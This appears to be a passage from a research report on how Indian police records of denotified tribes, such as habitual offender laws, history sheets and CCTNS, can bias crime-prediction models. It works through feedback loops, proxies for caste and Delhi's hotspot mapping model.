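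Police could also put people under surveillance through state police regulations, some of them older than independence. These regulations tell officers when to open a history sheet, a file on a person under continuing surveillance. They did not adopt the conviction rule.

| | Criminal Tribes Act | State habitual offender laws | History sheets in Madhya Pradesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes on the list | Members of a notified community | People with repeated convictions | People whom police believe to be living by crime |
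| Conviction needed | No | Yes | No |
| Who decides | Provincial government, then a magistrate | State government and district officers | District police superintendent |
| Role of caste or tribe | Legal ground for listing | None in the definition | Recorded among personal details |

A rule based on convictions can still select the same communities if police arrest them more often for minor things. Article 14's *How Poverty-Struck Tribals Become ‘Habitual Offenders’* describes this from cases its writers handled as lawyers in and around Bhopal, the capital of Madhya Pradesh. *Everyday policing is casteist*, an IDR article by one of their colleagues, gives the examples of two people arrested for gambling because they were playing cards by the road and someone charged under the Arms Act for having a knife. Most people never acquire a record for such things because no officer is watching. Someone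 whom police watch constantly can be charged repeatedly, and after enough convictions the law treats that person as a habitual offender without any reference to caste.

In March 2025 the central government told Parliament that habitual offender laws were still in operation in 14 states and union territories. That appears to be the latest nationwide count. In 2026 Singh was still calling for the states to repeal these laws. *Habitual Offender Laws in India*, a study guide for civil-service candidates from Shankar IAS Parliament, names ten of the 14: Delhi, Goa, Gujarat, Himachal Pradesh, Jammu and Kashmir, Karnataka, Punjab, Rajasthan, Telangana and Uttar Pradesh. Gujarat defended its law by saying it is not meant to harass any community. Goa replied that it has no denotified tribes.

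Several state governments hardly use their habitual offender laws. Optimize IAS, a study guide, reports that Punjab keeps no register and had issued no orders in five years, and that Odisha had registered no cases in the same period. Andhra Pradesh had nobody in jail under its law. Telangana called its law redundant but also preventive, and Uttar Pradesh said its Control of Goondas Act of 1970 covers the same matters. The Hindu lists Punjab among the states that were moving to discontinue the law.

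Haryana had already done so, with the *Punjab Habitual Offenders (Control and Reform) Haryana Repeal Act, 2004*. But in 2025 its cabinet approved new prison rules that define "habitual offender" again, as The Tribune's *Cabinet clears Haryana Jan Vishwas Ordinance 2025* reported. The rules count offences over five years but exclude time in jail, so the count can span seven calendar years for someone who spends two of them in jail. Madhya Pradesh's 2024 prison law has a looser definition. Free Press Journal's *SC Admits Plea Challenging State Prison Law Over Bias Against Denotified Tribes* quotes it as covering prisoners sent to prison "repeatedly for their crimes", without specifying how many times or over what period.

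Indian prisons apply the label "habitual offender" unevenly. In 2022 they gave it to 1.9% of the country's 129,000 convicts, or roughly 2,450 people, but to 21.5% of convicts in Delhi. A gap that wide probably reflects how prisons classify people more than how convicts in Delhi behave.

### Inside a history sheet

Under the Madhya Pradesh Police Regulations, which date from 1937, the district superintendent decides whom the police put under surveillance. If the superintendent believes someone is living by crime, that person's name goes into the surveillance register and a circle inspector opens a history sheet. As quoted by the Supreme Court in *Gobind v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (1975), the regulations provide for surveillance of people, "whether or not previously convicted", whose conduct shows a determination to lead a life of crime. The superintendent may rely on earlier police notes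 about the person or on any other information.

The best-known history sheet in Indian law is Kharak Singh's. Police in Uttar Pradesh arrested him in 1941 over a gang robbery and released him for lack of evidence, but still opened a history sheet on him. Constables soon began knocking on his door at night. He took the state to the Supreme Court, which ended the night visits in 1962 but left most of the surveillance rules in place.

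Bokil and colleagues report that the registers first list where a person lives, their caste, age and identifying marks on the body. The file records caste even though caste is not a legal ground for opening it. A reader who knows which communities the British notified as criminal tribes can identify people from those communities by that entry alone.

The sheet then lists the person's habits and usual method of committing crimes. For someone with no convictions, a "method" can only be an officer's opinion, but it is kept in the same file as verified facts. Another part of the sheet covers property. Police may treat a motorcycle as unexplained wealth, as happened to Rana, a Pardhi man in Bhopal. Traffic police stopped him for riding without a helmet, asked for his surname and caste, and then questioned him about how he came to own the motorcycle. They arrested him when they did not like his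 answers.

The file also lists the person's associates and the places the person goes, so it includes people whom police have never accused of anything. In a community that lives in one settlement and marries within itself, most associates will be relatives and neighbours of the same caste. Rana told the researchers that he thinks twice before going to a tea stall with friends.

Officers at the Govindpura police station in Bhopal showed the researchers another record, which police must sign at least once a fortnight to confirm that they have personally followed or checked on the person it covers. This adds at least 26 entries a year, even if the person does nothing wrong. A long file therefore shows how closely police have watched someone, but readers can easily mistake it for a long history of wrongdoing.

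Police files are harder to close than to open. Uttar Pradesh's regulations normally end the surveillance of an ordinary thief or burglar once he has stayed out of jail and free of suspicion for two years, unless the superintendent decides otherwise. But the police decide whom to suspect, so a man whose community they blame for every local theft may never go two years without suspicion. In Madhya Pradesh, Bokil and colleagues found no limit on what officers may put into their registers. A court application against the regulations also objects that police can keep fingerprints indefinitely, according to The Leaflet's *Madhya Pradesh’s new police law comes under Supreme Court scrutiny*.

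Some of the rules cited in the application still refer openly to criminal tribes. Madhya Pradesh's regulations require police to keep a register of them and track "wandering gangs". Uttar Pradesh's regulations require history sheets and village notebook entries for such tribes. The Punjab Police Rules of 1934 provide for registering the tribes' male children at birth. The application does not establish how many stations still follow these rules, and some may no longer be used. But the rules were still on the books when the application reached the court in December 2025, more than seventy years after the Act behind them was repealed.

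### The Pardhis of Bhopal

The applicant is the Criminal Justice and Police Accountability Project, a research and litigation group in Bhopal founded by the lawyers Nikita Sonavane and Ameya Bokil. Most of what is known about the policing of denotified tribes in Madhya Pradesh comes from its work. Its members spent time in police stations and with Pardhis in Bhopal, a community of traditional hunters whom the British had notified as a criminal tribe. Many of them now live by picking waste, begging and doing odd jobs.

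On the evening of 15 June 2019, the researchers were at the Kolar Road police station on other business when its chief told officers that car thefts were rising. He said the thieves were the local Pardhis and ordered officers to visit their settlement at night and detain anyone who was outside. No one present objected. Police files would then record "suspicious activity" for each person detained.

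The researchers heard this order themselves, and it shows how a belief about a community becomes a record about individuals. The officer started with the community and then looked for people in it to record. Anyone who later read the files would see several Pardhis listed for suspicious activity on the same night and might well conclude that the officer had been right.

Much of the rest relies on what Pardhis told the researchers. They described beatings, including of children, and bribes equivalent to $250 to $1,500 to avoid a new police record or an addition to an old one. If their accounts are accurate, the files also leave out some people who could pay. Rana wanted more cameras in the city so that police could see who was really committing the crimes.

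Fieldwork of this kind can establish that a practice exists and how it works, but not how common it is in Madhya Pradesh, let alone in Tamil Nadu or Punjab, where police work under different rules and with different communities. The Project also litigates against the police it studies. Sonavane and Srujana Bej, who wrote the essay on AI-based policing, co-wrote *Settled Habits, New Tricks* with three others, so the essay and the fieldwork do not independently confirm each other.

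### What the arrest records show

The Project's statistical studies are less exposed to this problem because they use the state's own records. The first, *Countermapping Pandemic Policing*, led by Pradhan (2020), examined 34,000 arrest records and 500 FIRs from the pandemic and concluded that police had used their wide powers disproportionately against marginalised communities. The Project later studied the policing of alcohol and, in *Wildlife Policing* (2022), prosecutions under the wildlife protection law, which affects communities that used to hunt.

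*Drunk on Power* (2021), the alcohol study, is the largest of the studies. It used 562,118 arrest records from 20 districts and 540 randomly chosen first information reports (FIRs), according to Gajbhiye's *The Colonial and Casteist Undertones of Policing in Madhya Pradesh, India* (2021). The records cover 2018 to 2020. People from marginalised castes accounted for 56.35% of arrests for alcohol offences, and 11% of those arrested belonged to denotified tribes, according to The Leaflet's report on the court application.

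An earlier article, The Leaflet's *Over 64% of Accused under Excise Laws are SC/ST, Nomadic Tribes*, gives a higher figure, but it covers only the districts of Bhopal, Jabalpur and Betul. A fair comparison would set each district's arrests against that district's own population. The figure looks very high against the SC and ST share of the state's population, which was about 37% in the 2011 census, but STs alone were over 40% of Betul's population.

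At the Ghamapur police station in Jabalpur, 441 of the 509 women arrested for alcohol offences, or 87%, were from one denotified community, the Kuchbandhiya. Police had arrested some of them between 23 and 28 times. The community's share of the local population could not plausibly be large enough to explain this. Some Kuchbandhiya women may well have been brewing or selling liquor, but people elsewhere do the same without being arrested, and they cannot be counted from arrest records. In a dataset with one row per arrest, a woman arrested 28 times would count as much as 28 women arrested once each.

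The newest study covers Guna, a district in the north of the state. The Crossbill's *Report finds majority of arrests in Guna district target oppressed communities* reports a sample of 20,705 online arrest records from 18 police stations between January 2019 and July 2024. Marginalised communities accounted for 71.7% of the arrests, and denotified tribes for about 15% (3,126). The study appeared while the Supreme Court was criticising the state's police over the death of Deva, a young man from the Pardhi denotified tribe, in custody in the same district. Article 14's *The Death Of A Bridegroom In Custody* tells his story.

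The 71.7% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether "marginalised" includes OBCs, who are a very large part of the state's population. If it does, the figure may be no higher than these groups' combined share of the population. The 15% for denotified tribes is more informative. The Leaflet describes it as far above their share of the population, but no official count of them exists. In 2008 a national commission estimated that denotified and nomadic communities together made up roughly a tenth of all Indians. By that broad definition, 15% would be about one and a half times their national share, but by a narrower one it could be many times their share. Whoever sorted the names also had to decide which communities to count as denotified tribes, and that choice affects the 15%.

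Together, the studies are good evidence that police in parts of Madhya Pradesh arrest people from some denotified communities far out of proportion to their numbers, often for petty offences. However, the studies cannot separate the effect of heavier policing from that of any real difference in offending. The Ghamapur findings also suggest that averages are a poor guide, because a state-wide rate for denotified tribes would hide a station where police repeatedly arrested women from one community.

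### From paper files to CCTNS

CCTNS began with the standard forms used in a criminal case. The core forms record the FIR, the details of the crime, the arrest, the seizure of property and the final police report to the court, and further forms record the verdict and any appeal. One FIR can lead to several arrests and many later entries, so the network gains far more records about people each year than the nearly six million FIRs it receives.

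Caste enters this system mainly through the caste boxes on the older national arrest form. On the checklist at the end of that form, the officer also records whether the person is a "recidivist" and has a past criminal record, but does not have to cite a conviction under a habitual offender law. Two officers could mark the same man differently if one went by whether a court had convicted him twice and the other by whether the station had a history sheet on him.

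The national set of forms does not include history sheets, but states can add to the common system. A senior officer in Bhopal told Bokil and colleagues that Madhya Pradesh uses CCTNS as a repository of all criminals. It holds history sheets, fingerprints, footprints and files on "goondas", a police term for people thought likely to commit assaults or disturb the peace. It also holds details of accused people's relatives, which police record for what they call a deterrent effect. The researchers also met a 16-year-old Pardhi whose fingerprints and photographs police had taken by force, although Indian law provides for children to have a fresh start.

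The officer's account is good evidence that these files are in the system, but it does not show whether caste has its own searchable field or appears only in a scanned page or a line of notes. An administrator can empty a field for the whole state in one operation, whereas removing the same word from free text means finding it in every file. Uttar Pradesh's order to remove the caste fields from CCTNS would therefore not necessarily remove a community's name that an officer had typed into a history sheet.

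Police want to expand their use of CCTNS. Bokil and colleagues report a hope that it will replace all paper registers by 2030, and officers at every level told them that technology makes their work easier. One officer in charge of the system at a local station complained only that the tools did not work well enough. Some states also plan to build crime mapping and prediction on the system.

CCTNS is part of the Interoperable Criminal Justice System, which connects police records with those of courts, prisons, prosecutors and forensic laboratories. The government's slogan for the system is "one data, one entry", meaning that an official enters a detail once and the other agencies reuse it. This saves work and prevents copying errors, but a prison officer can also receive a police description of someone without knowing what it was based on.

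Madhya Pradesh's 2024 prison law already connects habitual offender status with police records. According to The Leaflet's summary of the Project's application to the Supreme Court, section 29(7) gives prisons access to police "criminal history" records, section 6(3) puts habitual offenders in separate wards alongside "high-risk" prisoners, and section 28 allows officials to refuse parole on habitual offender status alone. The Project has asked the Court, which had already condemned caste discrimination in prisons, to strike these provisions down.

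If the linked system had a single column headed "habitual offender", it could contain "yes" for a man in Goa with repeated convictions, a prisoner in Madhya Pradesh whom courts had jailed more than once, and a Pardhi whom police suspected but no court had convicted. A programmer who received only that column could not tell the three cases apart.

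## How a category in the records reaches a model

A community's name can affect a model's output by five routes. It can be an input, which is the only route that deleting the caste column reliably closes. It can also shape the outcome that the model learns to predict, or determine whose details get into the records. Even without the caste column, it can survive in other columns, such as surname or address, or in officers' notes and the codes on a drop-down menu.

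### Five routes from record to model

If a developer feeds a whole Indian arrest memo of the older kind into a model, the input includes the caste box. Labels that police create can also become inputs. From 2012, Chicago's police used a computer-generated list that ranked people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. One of its fields was gang affiliation, a police label that doesn't require a conviction. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) reports that the mayor's office said the list no longer used this field, but the police department confirmed that it did.

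A category can also affect the target variable, as when officers mark "likely to commit another crime" more often for people of one caste. Software trained on past decisions to open history sheets would have the same problem if superintendents opened them more readily on Pardhis than on other people with similar records.

Sometimes the category determines whether a record exists. The Bhopal station chief's order to detain Pardhis at night would put them in the files, but not people of other castes who were also out. Records also depend on which crimes police investigate. Richardson and colleagues cite estimates that 49% of American businesses and 25% of households have been victims of white-collar crime, compared with rates of 1.06% for violent crime and 7.37% for property crime. The estimates probably don't cover the same periods or define victims in the same way, so the exact ratios mean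 little. But police investigate far less fraud than street crime, so a model trained on their files will learn little about fraudsters.

A model can use proxies for caste even when the data has no caste column. A surname may be enough to indicate caste. Even if someone has dropped a caste surname, their father may have kept it, and Indian police record parents' names. An address in a settlement where mostly one community lives can also indicate caste, as can an occupation such as waste-picking. None of these identifies caste with certainty, but a proxy is useful to a model if it is right more often than chance. Western researchers have studied for decades which attributes act as proxies for race. Sambasivan and colleagues argue that developers elsewhere often can't rely on such research, so an Indian developer may not know which columns to check.

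Free text and permitted codes are easy to overlook. If an officer writes that a suspect "lives in the Pardhi camp", a language model that summarises the file will read the community's name there. Codes can cause subtler problems. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports that Los Angeles police normally record the people they arrest as Asian, black, Latino, white or other, but occasionally as "Korean" or "Filipino". The officer may ask the person or guess, so two Korean men arrested on the same day could have different codes that neither of them chose.

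### Equal offending and unequal records

The earlier relation between reoffending and rearrest extends to any offence that police may or may not record. For each group:

recorded rate = offence rate × chance that police record an offence

Imagine a district of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom belong to a community that the British once listed as a criminal tribe. Each year, 5% of people commit an offence, both in the community and in the rest of the population. Police watch the community closely and record 60% of its offences, but only 20% of everyone else's.

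Listed community: 5% × 60% = 3%

Everyone else: 5% × 20% = 1%

The police files now list 30 people from the community and 90 others, so the community makes up a quarter of the offenders on file but a tenth of the district's population.

A developer deletes the caste column and keeps the addresses. Suppose 80% of the community lives in one settlement, along with 5% of everyone else. The settlement then has 800 + 450 = 1,250 residents, and 64% of them belong to the community. Its recorded rate is a weighted average of the two groups' rates:

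(0.64 × 3%) + (0.36 × 1%) = 2.28%

In the rest of the district, only 200 of 8,750 people belong to the community, and the recorded rate is 1.05%. A model given only addresses will rate people in the settlement as about 2.2 times as risky as people elsewhere, although everyone in the district is equally likely to offend.

The 450 outsiders in the settlement get the higher score too. The 200 community members who live elsewhere get a lower score than they would have had with the caste column. If the developer also keeps surnames and fathers' names, and those names distinguish the two groups better than an address does, the scores will move back toward 3% and 1%.

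An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. If police behave the same way next year, about 2.28% of people in the settlement will again get a record, as the model predicted.

The example assumes that each offender commits one offence, that police never record an innocent person, and that the chance of a record depends on who committed the offence, not on where they live. The table shows how changing one thing affects the recorded rates.

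| Change to the example | Settlement | Elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.28% | 1.05% | 2.2 |
| Police record 20% of offences in both groups | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Both groups are equally likely to live in the settlement | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1 |
| Police record 60% of offences by settlement residents and 20% of all others, whatever the offender's community | 3% | 1% | 3 |

Of these changes, only equal recording removes the cause of the gap. If the community lived evenly spread across the district, addresses would no longer matter, but its members would still have three times the recorded rate of everyone else, and a model that used surnames could reproduce the difference. In the last row, officers who ignore caste but watch one settlement more closely create a larger gap between addresses than officers who single out the community wherever its members live.

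Police records alone can't be used to show that offending is equal. If 15% of the community offended and police recorded 20% of offences in both groups, the files would contain the same 3% and 1%. Researchers need a measure of offending that does not come from the police, such as a survey, to tell the two situations apart. They could also calculate the true figure if they knew the recording rates (3% ÷ 60% = 5%).

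### How predictions create new records

When police act on a model's scores, they change the data that the next model learns from. Suppose officers spend more time in the settlement and record a fifth more offences there, although the residents behave as they did before. The settlement's recorded rate rises from 2.28% to 2.74%, and it now looks 2.6 times as risky as the rest of the district, up from 2.2 times.

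The extra fifth comes from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), the best-known early study of this feedback loop. They compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived. To make the estimate, they applied rates of drug use from a national health survey to a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

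Lum and Isaac then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American sellers of crime-prediction software, for every day of 2011. The algorithm used the type, place and time of past crimes, but not race. It would still have targeted Black people for policing at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. Location had the same effect as the settlement address in the example. They also simulated officers finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The predicted difference between targeted and untargeted places kept growing.

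Critics pointed out that PredPol didn't predict drug crime, and The Markup (2021), an American news site, notes that the study used none of the predictions the company had made for police. Lum answered some objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a page from her organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). She had chosen drug crime because a health survey offered an independent comparison, and the data included reports that had not led to an arrest. Another objection was that people do not always take drugs at home. This weakens the comparison with the survey but not the simulation, which shows how the algorithm responds to extra crimes wherever the original ones took place. However, the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation does not show how much more crime officers find.

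*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing mathematically as an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood, and past crime records set the starting numbers. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their only officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. They add no ball for the other neighbourhood that day, even if crime occurred there.

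Suppose patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to the first neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the second. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would split them about 48 to 52. In the urn model, all patrols go to the second neighbourhood in the long run.

The case of exactly equal crime rates matters more for inherited labels. The urn then settles on a random split, which averages out over many runs to the split in the starting records. If old files gave one settlement 90% of the balls, it would on average keep getting 90% of the patrols, and the officer's later findings would not tend to correct this.

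Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that police discover. If officers spend 90% of their time in one neighbourhood, the program discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other. In urn simulations with Oakland data, this brought patrols close to the true split between two areas, which was 56.7% for the busier one. Without the correction, that area received 100% of patrols. The remedy only works if analysts know where officers went and which crimes they discovered themselves, and a plain table of offences by place and date doesn't include either.

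Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby, and counting these reports greatly changes how patrols are divided. With equal weight on reports and discoveries, the urn formula gives the 11% neighbourhood about 54% of patrols, close to the correct 52%. The error is bigger when crime rates are further apart. With rates of 5% and 15%, the second neighbourhood gets 82% of patrols instead of the correct 75%. These results depend on residents everywhere reporting crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues consider doubtful.

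### Thirteen American jurisdictions

Lum and Isaac's study and the urn model show what a feedback loop could do. Richardson and colleagues looked for real prediction systems that might have used records of unlawful policing. They chose 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed prediction systems and where official investigations, court rulings or settlements had addressed corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal police work. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the prediction system. In the other four, the public evidence did not settle whether it was. The 13 are not a representative sample of American police forces, and finding that the data was available does not establish that the systems used it.

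The evidence is strongest for Chicago, where the link from records to risk scores is documented for arrests and gang labels. Data released in 2017 covered 398,684 people, and most of the variables came from arrests, not convictions. More than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, and almost 70% of that group had a high risk score. The list scored 56% of the city's Black men under 30, and federal investigators had found that police treated this group unlawfully.

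In New Orleans, officials' slides list police reports and cards from street encounters among the sources used by Palantir, a data company that worked for the city from 2012. The Justice Department had found unlawful stops and discriminatory policing there, but no public document shows whether anyone removed the affected records. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the link between biased policing and prediction software is only inferred. A federal court found that the sheriff's office had made racially biased traffic stops. The office shared data with local police forces that used prediction software, but Richardson and colleagues found no proof that its records went into any of those systems.

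They also doubt that anyone can clean such data afterwards, because several kinds of manipulation may affect the same file. Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, has argued that researchers should find and correct the biases instead of rejecting police data altogether. The disagreement is largely about whether analysts can learn how the recording rate differs between groups. Without that information, they can't do the division that recovers the true 5% in the settlement example.

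### When victims report the crime

PredPol and other companies answered Lum and Isaac more directly by leaving out arrests and relying on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, while police at the scene make about 6%. Patrols therefore have much less influence over this data, but police still decide how to classify a complaint. Richardson and colleagues note that Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012.

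Victims also differ in how often they go to the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey in which the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% by district. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on only the reported crimes and used it to predict the 50 square kilometres with the most crime each day. In Usaquén, where victims reported least, the model predicted only 20.4% of the true number of hotspots. In Kennedy, a high-reporting district, it predicted 126.1%. Patrols in the simulation did not affect the data, so feedback did not cause these errors.

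Akpinar and colleagues also tried to correct the predictions by dividing each area's predicted crime by its district's reporting rate. This made the number of hotspots per district much more accurate, but the hotspots were often still in the wrong places within a district. Fixing that would have required separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. The same problem would arise with caste if reporting differed between two hamlets that share a police station.

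Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in Bogotá, so missing records there meant too little protection. In India, police might record members of a denotified community too often as suspects, while those members rarely report crimes against them. A model that identifies suspects could then flag people from the community's settlement too often, and a model that allocates patrols could send too few officers there.

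Distrust of the police does not always lead to low reporting, however. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which people's views of police fairness strongly influenced whether they reported crimes. But Akpinar and colleagues describe an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults between Black people, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. Researchers should therefore measure reporting rates among Dalit and Adivasi victims before concluding that they are lower.

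Some newer simulations treat crimes and reports as separate quantities. In the model of Bolivia in *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a reform that makes people trust the police can raise the number of reports without any increase in crime. Similarly, a Dalit neighbourhood might look more dangerous in the data if its police station starts accepting complaints it used to turn away. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose reports differ from those of similar areas, but warns that this difference does not measure how much crime is missing from the records.

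### Tests on real patrols

Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom founded PredPol, tested for bias in a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target areas from either the algorithm or a human analyst, assigned at random, and they did not know which. The algorithm used data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but so much more crime took place there that arrests per crime were similar or lower.

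This is good evidence that, in the short run, the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. It is little help in detecting a bias that both shared, because the analysts and the algorithm could draw on the same past records. The trial also could not show the effect of relying on the algorithm alone for years, because days using the algorithm alternated with days using the analysts' maps.

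Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol and found less reassuring results. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes behind PredPol's predictions, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare places of similar predicted risk with and without the extra police attention. The patrols prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes. They also widened racial disparities in arrests for serious violence, because arrests of white people fell, and in traffic incidents, where there were signs that police arrested more Black people.

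Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the model. If patrols deter burglars, fewer burglaries enter the data and the area's score can fall. Recorded traffic offences may rise with more patrols because officers are there to see them. The alcohol offences for which police in Jabalpur repeatedly arrested Kuchbandhiya women are probably more like traffic offences, so a model trained on them would be more likely to send officers back.

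The most recent of these comparisons suggests that the loop can occur without AI. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore with a PredPol-style model and with simpler maps of past crime, using eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting. The PredPol-style model was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight combinations and had the smallest racial gap in police relative to crime in six. But its patrols became more uneven across neighbourhoods in all eight, compared with six for a map of the past month's crime and three for a map of the past year's.

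When the PredPol-style model used data only on aggravated assaults, patrols shifted toward Black neighbourhoods, but when it used data on all crimes, they mostly shifted toward white ones. The simulation treats the city's crime records as a complete list of its crimes and gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. It can therefore show how a feedback loop develops from those records, but not how biased the records already were.

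All these tests used data from cities in the Americas, so none of them provides a recording rate for an Indian community. Sambasivan and colleagues counted 138 papers from 2019 and 2020 at the leading conference on fairness in algorithms. Only one paper, on predictive policing in Delhi, dealt in any depth with a non-Western setting.

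## Police prediction and investigation systems

In *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System* (2020), Vidushi Marda, who works on technology regulation, and Shivangi Narayan, a sociologist, studied how the city's police collect the data behind a crime map. In 2026 a second team published a prediction model for Delhi, with its formula and a dataset. Both studies concern systems that rank places. Several states, and now the central government, also want systems that find people, but much less information about those is public.

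### Delhi's crime map

Delhi Police began developing the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS) in 2015 with an institute of India's space agency. *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, by the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, describes CMAPS as a web application that would give every police station live maps of crime hotspots, patterns of criminal behaviour and analysis of suspects. It was to draw data from emergency calls and the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS).

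Narayan's *What ails smart policing in India?* (2017) describes a simpler version that plotted 13 kinds of crime. It used no CCTNS data, partly because the two systems were not fully connected and partly because the FIRs in CCTNS had no map coordinates. But in *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, a 2020 article for The Polis Project, Narayan wrote that the map used FIRs as well as calls. The discrepancy matters because officers sometimes write a suspect's caste into an FIR, as they did in Etawah, whereas callers usually report a crime without knowing who did it.

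In an Analytics India Magazine interview, *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19*, Marda said that she and Narayan had hoped to examine datasets, models and results. After spending time inside the force, they decided to start with how staff created the data. They studied the Digital Mapping Division, where staff still mapped hotspots by hand. Narayan talked to officers, emergency call takers and the company that supplied the mapping software.

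Marda and Narayan identified three kinds of bias. Historical bias comes from prejudices that exist before data is recorded. One officer told Narayan that illegal immigrants and Muslim neighbourhoods were responsible for Delhi's crime, and Marda says emergency call takers took poorer callers less seriously. Representational bias occurs when some groups appear in the data too often or too rarely. Call takers said that people in "posh areas" did not ring the emergency number, while poor people did. Measurement bias occurs when an entry describes an event poorly. The call takers' location database worked badly for temporary settlements without standard addresses, and their opinion of a caller could affect which type of crime they entered.

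Some of these biases make an area look more dangerous on the map, and others make it look safer. If people in a poor area call twice as often as people in a rich one, but call takers dismiss half of their calls, the two areas will look the same. Marda and Narayan had no dataset for measuring either effect, so their study is good evidence of how errors get into the map, but not of which neighbourhoods end up looking more dangerous than they are.

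Narayan found that when crime maps contradicted officers' stereotypes about an area, the officers treated the maps as exceptions, but they took even a small rise in crime there as proof that they had been right. One officer showed her recent maps on which the Muslim areas he had blamed looked free of crime. When she pointed this out, he replied that the residents went out to steal in richer areas and did not want police attention at home.

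Narayan compares the CMAPS map to the colonial classification of criminal tribes. This is an inferred link, because the comparison relies on officers' beliefs and on history, and no public document shows that the map used a caste or tribe field. She also cites research finding that Dalit and Muslim men from slums are overrepresented in registers of habitual offenders. If the police ever completed the planned suspect analysis with CCTNS records, that part of CMAPS would be source-linked.

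The system also seems to offer its users less prediction than its name suggests. For *Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction*, Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary (2026) interviewed the head of Delhi's police control room, who called predictive models a new idea for the force and said that CMap, apparently the same system, shows where emergency calls were most frequent over the past year. The control room updates the map monthly and sends a list of busy places to district police chiefs, who suggest changes. The final list determines where most of the city's 802 patrol vehicles wait.

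### The 2026 hotspot model

Management researchers Sriram and Sinha and retired police officer Choudhary worked with Delhi Police on predicting street crime (snatching and robbery). The practical case for this is strong because victims usually report a street crime within minutes, so a nearby patrol may catch the thief. Police told the researchers that fewer than 15% of emergency calls about street crime become formal complaints (FIRs), so a map based on FIRs would miss most incidents.

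The police gave the researchers 65,057 records of calls from October 2019 to March 2021. They removed repeated calls about the same event, which left 51,230, and then discarded 5,295 with unusable coordinates. The remaining 45,935 calls each had a date, a time and a location. The police database also had the name of the police station and a written description of the place, but no field for the caste, religion or name of a victim or suspect.

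The model uses kernel density estimation, a way of turning separate points into a smooth map. Each past call becomes a small hill centred on the place where the crime happened. Where many hills overlap, the map is high, and the model predicts more crime there. The researchers gave each hill a third dimension for time of day, using a curve that wraps around midnight so that 11:50 pm and 12:10 am count as 20 minutes apart. Leaving out the terms for the width of each hill, the density at a place (x, y) and time t is:

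f(x, y, t) = Σᵢ (wᵢ / nᵢ) Σⱼ K(x − xᵢⱼ) × K(y − yᵢⱼ) × C(t − tᵢⱼ)

Here i runs over the past 52 weeks and j over the calls in each week. K is a bell curve, C is the curve for time of day, nᵢ is the number of calls in week i, and wᵢ is the weight of that week. The weights add up to 1.

Dividing by nᵢ means that if two weeks have equal weights but one had 300 calls and the other 600, each call from the quieter week counts twice as much. A robbery during the 2020 lockdown, when calls fell sharply, could therefore affect the map more than one in a normal week.

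The software searches for the weights and hill widths that would best have predicted the latest week's calls from the 52 weeks before, then uses them to predict the next week. Recent weeks therefore don't automatically get the most weight. For the week of 21 March 2021, the most influential weeks included the latest one and those 21, 32, 49 and 50 weeks back. The average hill width was about 50–80 metres from east to west, 85–120 metres from north to south, and roughly an hour in time. The software makes hills narrower where past calls were dense.

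The researchers divided Delhi into 36,263 boxes, each about 200 metres across, and ranked them for each four-hour period of the day. They marked the top 20% in red and the next 20% in yellow. Over 25 test weeks, from October 2020 to March 2021, they checked how many calls came from the red boxes.

| Method | Share of calls in the red boxes, by time of day |
|---|---|
| Calls from the same hours in the past week | 50–61% |
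| Calls from the same hours in the past 52 weeks | 68–75% |
| Full model, with calls from all hours in the past 52 weeks | 76–80% |

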